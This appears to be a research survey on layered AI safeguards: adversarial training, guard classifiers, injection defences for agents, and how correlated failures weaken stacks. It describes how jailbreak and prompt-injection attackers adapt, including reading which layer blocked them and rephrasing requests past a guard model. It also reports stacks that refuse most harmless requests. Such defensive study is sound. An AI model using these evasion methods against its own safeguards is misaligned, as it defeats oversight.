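*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) is one attempt to add a second stage to adversarial training. During training, an attack removes the internal feature associated with refusing, and the model learns to refuse anyway. A calibration step follows, partly to separate harmful requests from "pseudo-harmful" ones, which look dangerous but aren't. This addresses a likely side effect of the training, that the model refuses pseudo-harmful requests too, but calibration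 is not an input filter. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of combining latent adversarial training with an input filter. Such an experiment would test a model with and without the training, each with and without the same filter, under attacks tuned to each version.

### The same model with and without its safeguards

Anthropic has published the closest thing to that comparison for models already in use. Its Claude models train to resist prompt injection, and its browser agent, which reads and acts on web pages, adds safeguards outside the model. Anthropic tested four models in the browser with an internal attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The success rates are shares of all the attacks each model met, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure:

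| Model | Alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards did little for the most robust model, whose attack success rate fell from 8.0% to 7.6%, a drop within the margin of error. The improved safeguards lowered the success rate by 80% to 86% for all four models, and by 82% for Opus 4.5. They kept most of their benefit as the model behind them became more robust, unlike the test-time defence that Xing and colleagues put in front of robust versions of CLIP. However, the four models span only a narrow range of robustness.

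Anthropic calls this attacker adaptive. It uses a best-of-N method, which tries many variations and keeps those that work, so it can adapt to the safeguards based on the results. This adaptation is much weaker than computing gradients through the whole stack, and 100 attempts is far fewer than the thousands of queries that Shi's attacks used. The attacker may still be a fair model of an outsider with limited access.

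A low success rate per attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. More than a third of the targets therefore resisted all 100 attempts, while others were compromised quickly.

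Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show how much the value of outer safeguards depends on where the model works. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for attacks on a browser agent:

| Model | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
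| Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The safeguards cut successful attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by more than 90%. They helped much less when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat, citing the model card, reports that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the model failed even without safeguards. Because results vary so much by environment, a single figure for "Opus 4.6 with safeguards" would be of very little use.

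Gray Swan ran injection tests on Mythos Preview in several of these settings, according to *Gray Swan*, a page from the same outside summary. Its automated tool adapts its attacks and had up to 200 attempts in the coding tests. Using an outside attacker is better than having a developer test its own defences, but adapting to a model's responses is not the same as optimising against every layer. The attack rates would be easier to interpret if they were published with a list of the safeguards that were active while the tool refined its attacks.

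The newest models also make this comparison harder, because they resist nearly every attack in some tests. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview failed in only one of 148 browser tests, so adding them could prevent at most one failure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though the true success rate for similar attacks could still be a little over 2%. In a more general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Only stronger attacks can show whether an outer layer adds anything to such resistant models.

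A system prompt can still improve how a recent model handles harmful requests. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model's responses better than they were through the developer interface with no system prompt. The improvement appeared in both single questions and longer conversations.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Prompt injection works against the user, so a guard model can trust the user's request as a guide to what the model should do. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the guard model can't rely on the request in the same way and has to judge whether the content itself is dangerous.

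Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains two guard models on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of which content is harmful and which is permissible. To cover a new threat, developers can change the description and generate new training data. The training also uses large pools of harmless inputs and outputs to limit false refusals.

The input classifier reads only the user's input, while the output classifier reads only the model's answer and checks it as it is produced, so the system can stop an answer partway through. The output classifier catches many common jailbreaks because a useful answer has to contain the harmful information, however strange the prompt. An attacker might then ask for the answer in a form that the output classifier wouldn't recognise, so the input classifier is also meant to detect such requests.

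They especially target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work across many harmful requests. These matter more than isolated failures because someone planning a serious attack usually needs answers to a series of questions. People spent thousands of hours red-teaming the original system, which means trying to defeat it in order to find its weaknesses.

Classifiers that read inputs and outputs separately can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor built around an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the full conversation. Running such a classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computation, so lightweight classifiers screen every exchange first and pass only suspicious ones to classifiers that need more computation, an arrangement called a cascade.

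Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the light stage uses 1% as much compute as the heavy one and sends 1.5% of exchanges on to it. Average compute is then 1% + 1.5% = 2.5% of what running the heavy stage every time would use, a fortyfold reduction. False refusals also fall. If the light stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the heavy stage blocks 1% of those, users see refusals in only 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

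An attacker has to get past only one stage of a cascade, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the light first stage flags. With two parallel filters that can each block an exchange, the attacker has to get past both. If the first stage of a cascade flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 93%, which is less than either stage's own rate. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, so that it passes on anything even slightly suspicious. A cascade reduces compute and false refusals, but extra protection has to come from better classifiers.

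Perez and Sharma get some of that protection from linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra compute. They combine the probes with external classifiers, which improved robustness and reduced compute. A probe works inside the guarded model rather than at the input boundary, so it depends on that model in a way that a separate guard model doesn't. If developers retrain the guarded model against new attacks, its activations may change, and the probe may need retraining too.

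The complete system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of the baseline, a single exchange classifier applied to all traffic. This comparison doesn't show how much computation the new system uses relative to the 2025 pair. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

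This is strong evidence about the stack as a whole, because people attacked the complete system and could adapt their approach. The standard for success was demanding, though, and an attack that got full answers to five of the eight questions would not have met it. The result also doesn't show how much the model's own safety training contributed. Measuring that would require a second group of red-teamers, given the same time and questions, to attack the trained model with its classifiers switched off.

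### Thresholds in released products

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would suit such a test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of the versions released in November. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos lifts some of them for organisations Anthropic has approved. Attacks tuned separately to each configuration would show how much protection those safeguards add to the same trained model.

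Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of harmless or only slightly risky requests so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they do, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which makes a false alarm less annoying than a refusal would be. The 5% isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the Constitutional Classifiers, because a session can contain many exchanges and the safeguards cover different subjects.

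Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. As the replayed attacks on Gemini 2.5 showed, success against one known technique is weak evidence that a defence will stop the next one.

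OpenAI has recently put more effort into the inner layer. Its safeguards combine refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later monitoring to find and stop misuse. For GPT-5.6, it mainly strengthened the surrounding system, including with classifiers that read the model's activations. For the successor, GPT-6 Astra, it also worked on the model itself, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how many of the remaining requests the classifiers would stop.

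OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, using difficult examples from real traffic and human red-teamers. In the system card, OpenAI says it replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing, ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, and carried out internal and external human testing. Replays catch old weaknesses that have returned, but new attacks are needed to find new weaknesses in the retrained model.

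Astra's layers also exchange information. When OpenAI flags a user as potentially high-risk, the model can refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This lets most users keep a more permissive model, but it makes how well the model resists misuse depend on the account check. An evaluator who tests only flagged accounts would overestimate the model's resistance to an attacker whom OpenAI hasn't flagged.

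## Whether layers fail together

A second layer can help only with the attacks that the first one misses. If one layer lets through a share p₁ of attacks and another lets through a share p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2+\rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent, so that knowing whether one layer failed doesn't help to predict whether the other did. If the layers have equal failure rates and fail on exactly the same attacks, it is 1. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

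| Correlation ρ | Attacks that pass both layers |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

When the two layers' failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the second layer stops only 45% of the attacks that get past the first, although it stops 90% of all attacks. Improving both layers until each misses 5% would lower the share of attacks that get past both to 2.6% at the same correlation, which is still higher than the 1% that would get past two independent layers that each miss 10%.

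The rate at which two layers fail together can't exceed the lower of their individual failure rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two checks with error rates of 10% and 5%. They make the same mistake 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent and up to 5% of the time if not, so the shared error rate can differ tenfold even when each check's accuracy stays the same.

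*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extremely high safety usually requires defence-in-depth, because no single technique guarantees enough safety by itself. The level of safety that several techniques guarantee together depends on the correlation between their failures (ρ), which developers rarely measure.

### Why separately built layers still fail together

Reliability engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. If two versions of a program each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that such claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption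 on separately written programs and found that it did not hold. Programs written by language models have the same problem. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined programs from different models by majority vote and got only 43% to 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed. With programs from a single model, the figure was below 30%.

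Littlewood and Strigini explain why keeping two layers apart isn't enough. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a specific attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for detector B. Suppose that for any one attack the two detectors' failures really are independent. Averaged over all attacks, the joint miss rate is still

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_AQ_B+\operatorname{cov}\big(\theta_A(x),\,\theta_B(x)\big)$$

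where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Difficult | 10% | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each detector misses 10% of attacks overall, and neither influences the other. Together they miss 6.8%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, because the same kind of attack is difficult for both. An attacker who discovers that kind will send nothing else, and 67% of those attacks will get through.

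Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. A misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and B does the reverse. Each still misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.36%, less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The attacker gains nothing by favouring one kind, because the joint rate is the same for both.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to try to make layers different. "Separation" means keeping them away from common causes of failure, for instance by having different teams build them. It can at best approach independence, because the layers still receive the same inputs. "Forced diversity" means having the layers work by different methods. "Tailored diversity" means choosing each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to penetrate the others, as in the second example. Xie and colleagues tried something similar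 when they put random resizing in front of a model trained only on single-step attacks.

The two layers that miss the fewest attacks individually may therefore not make the best pair. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of attacks. Adding a layer that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two layers' misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 3.8%. Adding one that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1, leaves 3.2%, even though it misses four times as many attacks on its own.

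To find such pairs, designers need each layer's miss rate for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests of intrusion detectors, which look for hostile activity on computer networks, often gave only averages. Combining detectors can help even if their failures aren't independent. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier analysis of 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malware samples, which suggested significant gains from using more than one product.

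### Rules and judges for agent actions

A recent measurement shows how much the method behind each layer can matter. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to delete files or change a database, and developers often put gates in front of it that check each proposed action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one gate made of 174 fixed text patterns and four that were language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 sample actions, the gates should have blocked 560. These are the miss rates for two of the pairs, counting an action as caught if the gate referred it to a human:

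| Pair | Each alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The figures for the two judges imply a correlation of about 0.43. Together, the rules and the judge gave nearly as much protection as they would if they failed independently, although Yang stresses that the data don't prove independence.

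Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. If the layers are independent, n equals the number of layers. In the tests, n was 1.3 for the two judges and 2.1 for the rules with the judge. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. A DeepSeek judge shared misses with the other judges about as much as judges from the same company did with each other.

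A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the judges already handled the cases where the rule layer improved, so the extra rules caught no action that any combination of three judges had let through.

Layers need low miss rates as well as independent failures. The rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of actions that the original rules were not designed for. At that rate, it would let through about half of what a second layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

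No attacker adapted to the gates in this study, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The sample actions also came from the project that built the rule layer. On another team's collection, where every gate missed most cases, rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The low correlation in the table therefore applies to one collection of actions and may not hold against a determined attacker.

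### What two layers cost an attacker

The number of attempts an attacker needs is often more informative than the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose each of two layers lets through one random attempt in a thousand, and their failures are independent. A blind attacker, who learns only whether the whole attack worked, needs on average

$$\frac{1}{p_1p_2}=1000\times1000=1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tries}$$

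Now suppose the attacker learns which layer blocked each attempt and can solve the two separately. They search until something passes the first layer, keep it, and then search for something that passes the second:

$$\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}=1000+1000=2{,}000 \text{ tries}$$

The second layer multiplies the number of tries a blind attacker needs by a thousand, but only doubles the number an informed attacker needs. With three such layers, the blind attacker would need a billion tries and the informed attacker 3,000.

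These figures assume that each try is a fresh random draw and that the system allows unlimited tries. They also assume that the informed attacker can change the part of the attack that deals with the second layer without spoiling the part that passes the first. If every change affects both layers, as when one image perturbation has to fool a classifier and a detector, the number of tries needed may lie anywhere between the two figures. An attacker with gradients may need far fewer tries than either figure.

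The estimate that a blind attacker needs a million tries also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the correlation between failures were 0.5, about one random attempt in 2,000 would pass both layers, so the blind attacker would need no more tries than the informed one. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the million tries to about 91,000, and a small correlation has a larger effect when each layer fails less often.

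Littlewood and Strigini give a simple example of additive effort. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each of N servers, the total effort is N times that for one server. But if all the servers share a software flaw that lets the attacker in, the extra servers add almost no effort.

Wi-Fi routers provide a real example. Wi-Fi Protected Setup lets a device join a wireless network with an eight-digit PIN. The last digit can be calculated from the other seven, which leaves ten million possible PINs. But the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains that the router's reply revealed whether the first four digits were correct. An attacker could therefore find those four in at most 10,000 tries and the next three in at most 1,000.

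Limiting the number of tries helps by slowing the attacker. The manufacturer Technicolor said its routers locked for five minutes after five failures, and in its own test a full PIN search that used the revealing reply took about 189 hours. At the same pace, searching all ten million possibilities would take about 19 years, so the reply still removed most of the protection.

The equivalent precautions for a stack of AI safeguards are to give the same response whichever layer blocked a request, and to limit repeated attempts. But giving the same response also leaves honest users knowing less about why their requests were blocked.

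A defence's success against conventional attacks is weak evidence that each added layer multiplies the difficulty of an attack. McKenzie and colleagues found that an attack built for a complete safeguard pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, while conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time.

### Seven safeguards around two language models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how safeguards against jailbreaks fail together when an attacker adapts to them. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an open model that refuses few harmful requests, and repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more.

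Their main attacker was a genetic search, which recombines and selects prompts over many generations. It ran separately against each layer and favoured prompts that the layer admitted. A second attacker, a language model that rewrites its own prompts after reading the target's replies, had about a thirtieth of the budget. Both attacked the same 100 harmful requests, three times each. The table shows how often they got a harmful answer from Vicuna with one layer in place:

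| Layer | What it does | Genetic search | Rewriting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Rejects prompts containing improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Rejects prompts with unusual patterns of tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the network | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the network | 73% | 21% |
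| Guard model | Separately classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier discussions of diversity had mixed up three quantities:

- **Same behaviours.** Attack each layer separately and compare which harmful requests succeed. The prompts may differ from one layer to the next.
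- **Same prompts.** Give every layer an identical set of prompts and compare which ones succeed.
- **Assembled stack.** Connect all the layers and attack the whole system.

The joint-failure formula applies when every layer is tested on the same prompts, because in a real system one prompt has to get past every layer. But only an attack on the full stack measures what an attacker can achieve against it.

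### Running one attack twice with no defence

When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the layers on the same behaviours, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the layers share many weaknesses.

To check whether shared weaknesses explained the correlation between layers, the researchers ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no defence layers, using different random choices each time, and compared which requests succeeded. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Shared weaknesses between layers could not have caused this overlap, because there were no layers. The highest correlation for any pair of layers was only 0.026 above the control average, much less than the spread among the three control correlations.

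Most of the overlap arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often Vicuna without defences answered each request, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. This is an example of Littlewood and Strigini's covariance, and much of the shared difficulty comes from the model itself.

The control doesn't show that the layers are independent, and a correlation near 0.6 hurts the defender whatever its cause. The control does suggest that replacing one of these layers with a more unusual one may not reduce the correlation much, if the overlap comes mainly from requests that the model answers too readily.

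The Llama-2 results were inconclusive. The three control correlations, measured without a defence, varied widely (0.504, 0.237 and 0.171) because the search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changes made a large difference. After two runs, the control was 0.504 and no pair of layers exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but this no longer held after the third run.

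### Layers that do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every layer on the same 800 prompts, collected from all the searches on Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any of the prompts. The guard model blocked 786.

The filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in one optimised string of tokens, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search. Its value as a layer therefore depends on which kind of attack it faces.

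On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no defence, with a correlation of 0.965, so the probe added little protection. A high blocking rate can therefore be misleading unless the defence is also compared with the base model on the same prompts.

### Attacking the assembled stack

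The guard model did most of the blocking, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers without it. They predicted each stack's failure rate from its parts by counting the requests on which the separate attacks on every layer had succeeded. Then they ran the genetic search on the assembled stack. In this table, lower is better for the defender:

| Stack | Measured | Predicted from the parts | Best single layer |
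|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Vicuna, likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna, middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna, anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard | 6% | 1% | 5% |

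The six-layer Vicuna stack scored 0.573, compared with 0.473 predicted and 0.647 for the best single layer. The stack seemed to improve on that layer by only 7 points, less than half of the 17 predicted, and even this gain is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

Multiplying the six separate success rates gives 14%, which is not a valid prediction of the combined success rate even if the layers are independent. Each rate already includes Vicuna's own resistance, so the product counts that resistance six times.

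Chance in the search probably explains much of the gap between prediction and measurement, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions among the layers. The prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeded, and each search sometimes fails by bad luck. If two attacks on undefended Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only about 67%. The method would then show 7 points of protection with no defence in place. The gaps for the four pairs were similar, at 7 to 9 points, and with six searches, one is more likely to fail.

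The filter and the anomaly statistic together blocked almost none of the fluent prompts, so the predicted fall to 65% could hardly have come from their protection. Whatever the cause, the prediction was too optimistic in every test precise enough to reveal a difference.

Llama-2 has safety training, so its results are more relevant to whether adding layers helps a model that already resists attacks. Its failure rate was 15% alone, 6% with six layers and 5% with only the priming prompt. Outer layers seem to have helped, but one did as well as six. The 15% baseline is also too low. Prompts from the search against the perturbation aggregator worked on Llama-2 alone for 42% of requests, so the original search had missed many successful attacks.

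### False refusals add up differently

Layers produce fewer false refusals in total when their mistakes overlap. Two layers that each block 10% of harmless requests will together block 19% if their mistakes are independent, but only 14.5% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. Diversity that helps two layers catch more attacks can therefore make them block more harmless requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the Vicuna stack on 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no defences and between 8% and 39% with a single layer, depending on the layer. For 60% of the requests, at least one layer on its own led to a refusal, so the stack would have refused 60% if it refused only those requests. If the layers made mistakes independently, the expected rate would have been 81%. The full seven-layer stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that Vicuna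 had answered with each layer on its own.

The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a benchmark of excessive refusals. These requests are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, but refusing nearly all of them makes the stack's 2% attack success rate less impressive. On Llama-2, none of 300 attack attempts on the seven-layer stack succeeded, but it also refused every harmless request in both collections.

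### The guard model and the second attacker

The guard model looked by far the strongest layer against the genetic search, reducing attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, but the rewriting attacker got past it 19% of the time. More attempts can't explain the rewriting attacker's higher success rate, since it typically tried 24 candidate prompts per request and the genetic search tried 720.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the kind of prompt. The genetic search wraps the request in framing sentences, and the guard flags the result as a jailbreak. The rewriting attacker changes the request itself into something the guard classifies as harmless.

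The rewriting attacker succeeded only 22% of the time without any layer, so the guard barely hindered it. The refusal-priming prompt, which hadn't helped at all against the genetic search, cut this attacker's success to 7%. A team picking a single layer would therefore pick a different one depending on which attacker it tested against.

An attacker can use both methods. If an attempt counts as successful when either method works, attackers got past the guard 21% of the time and past each of the other layers at least 69% of the time. The guard was still the best single layer, but it failed seven times as often as it did against the genetic search alone.

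### How far the measurements reach

Both target models date from 2023, have only about seven billion parameters, and are much weaker than the models that developers now protect with layered safeguards. The study covers single prompts, not long conversations or prompt injection. The second attacker also had a small budget, so its success rates may be far too low.

An automated grader judged whether each answer was harmful, and its verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated judgements of the same text. It declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, which a second grader then labelled. One author checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and labelled 494 harmful, while the automated graders had labelled 402 harmful. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they matter when two layers differ by a few points. Using the human labels where available didn't change the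 main finding about correlations.

The method works best when the defences are fairly weak. If a layer blocks almost everything, it has too few failures to correlate with another layer's. Testers would therefore need much larger tests or stronger attackers to find out whether the rare failures of better safeguards coincide.

None of the layers was adversarially trained for the experiment, and neither target model was retrained against these attacks. The results therefore can't show whether adversarial training makes a model's failures overlap more or less with those of the filters in front of it. Alotaibi and Ahmed propose a test that would help, which is to strengthen the model's safety training and leave the other layers unchanged. If the layers share failures because they all surround the same vulnerable model, the failures of the unchanged layers should become less correlated.

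## When layers break each other or the task

Layers can interfere with each other even when nobody is attacking. If one layer changes text that a later layer or the task needs, the agent may be unable to finish its work. The attack success rate then falls, because an agent that does nothing can't do anything harmful. A fault that crashed an agent at random in nine runs out of ten would cut an attack success rate of 13% to 1.3%, even if no layer detected an attack. The problem was easy to see in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, which refused most harmless requests. It can be harder to see in an agent, where the cause may lie several steps before the failure.

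### Sixty-six stacks on the same tasks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Composer*, measured this interference in agents that face prompt injection. They built 13 published defences into one agent. Nine mark, filter or rewrite the text the model reads, or add reminders to it. Of the other four, one limits which tools the model may use, one checks each proposed tool call, and two clean the text that tools return.

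Choosing up to four of the 13 gives 19,045 possible ordered stacks. Chen and colleagues picked five four-layer stacks and tested them along with every smaller stack they contain, for a total of 66 configurations, including the undefended agent. The study covers 26,222 runs, including follow-up tests.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Each configuration had 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one, using the same fixed attack texts throughout. The last column below counts attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent made any call that can change something, such as sending a message. Many tasks require such calls, so a low figure isn't always good.

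| Stack | Harmless tasks finished | Tasks finished under attack | Attack success | Success or state-changing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 53.9% |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Delimiters put markers around text from outside, and the tool filter removes tools the task doesn't need. Together they stopped nearly every fixed attack and barely reduced the number of completed tasks. The four-layer stack stopped one more attack out of 240 but completed only two of 40 harmless tasks. It made no state-changing call in any attacked run, even when the user had asked for one. It used three times as many tokens as the undefended agent but ran faster, presumably because most runs broke down early.

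The size of the collapse depends on the model. With the same four layers, Qwen-Max finished 47.5% of harmless tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished 50.0%. Those were still the lowest completion rates among the four configurations Chen and colleagues tried on each model. With the light pair, the two models finished 62.5% and 67.5%.

A team might accept some lost work in exchange for better protection against a determined attacker. To see whether the heavier stack offered any, Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each complete stack, taking account of its layers and their order, and ran them 100 times. They also replayed the same attacks with no defence:

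| Stack | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and tool filter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| All four layers | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The light pair and the four-layer stack ended up level. The attacks differ from row to row, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the extra layers improved security. The four-layer stack's figure, which was zero in the last column of the earlier table, also rose to 39.0%, compared with 31.0% for the light pair.

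An automated search with up to five tries per task also got past each stack on one task out of eight or ten. The attack that beat the four-layer stack failed when Chen and colleagues replayed it against the undefended agent. They explain that the search had fitted the attack to the defences' altered version of the text. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows how layers that rewrite text could create new vulnerabilities.

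### Three ways the layers got in each other's way

Each layer of the four-layer stack worked tolerably by itself. The completion rate on harmless tasks was 67.5% with Spotlighting, 72.5% with PromptArmor, 57.5% with TaskShield and 72.5% with CommandSans. If each layer had independently reduced the completion rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate for the full stack would have been about 40%.

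Three of the authors compared the stack's 38 failures with runs of each layer alone and of smaller stacks on the same tasks. They attributed six failures to a single layer and 30 to interactions between layers, and could not classify the other two. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call.

Chen and colleagues then traced the causes in smaller stacks, mostly pairs, and found three recurring problems.

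A defence layer can remove information that the task needs. In one case, a user asked the agent to post an exact message to the Slack channel with the most members. A paraphrasing layer reworded the request, changing "can everybody write me" to "could everyone send me", so the agent found the right channel but posted the wrong words. Passing the original request to both the planner and TaskShield, which checks tool calls, restored the wording. TaskShield also blocked the message when it did not receive the membership lists that justified the choice of channel. This happened with TaskShield alone too, so it isn't strictly a conflict between layers.

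Running two defences in the wrong order can break a task. Another user asked the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans deletes text that looks like a command but skips anything shorter than eight characters, so it would have left this seven-character title alone. However, Spotlighting ran first and added an eight-character marker to each word, which lengthened the title to 23 characters. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote " me" into the file. When CommandSans ran first, the agent copied the title correctly in all four runs.

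A defence can break the task if it is applied too broadly. Spotlighting also added its marker to a file's ID, "3", so the tool returned a "file not found" error when the agent passed it the marked ID. Exempting file IDs from marking solved this. In a related test, exempting them only from CommandSans did not help, because Spotlighting had already changed them.

### Repairing the stack, or removing a layer

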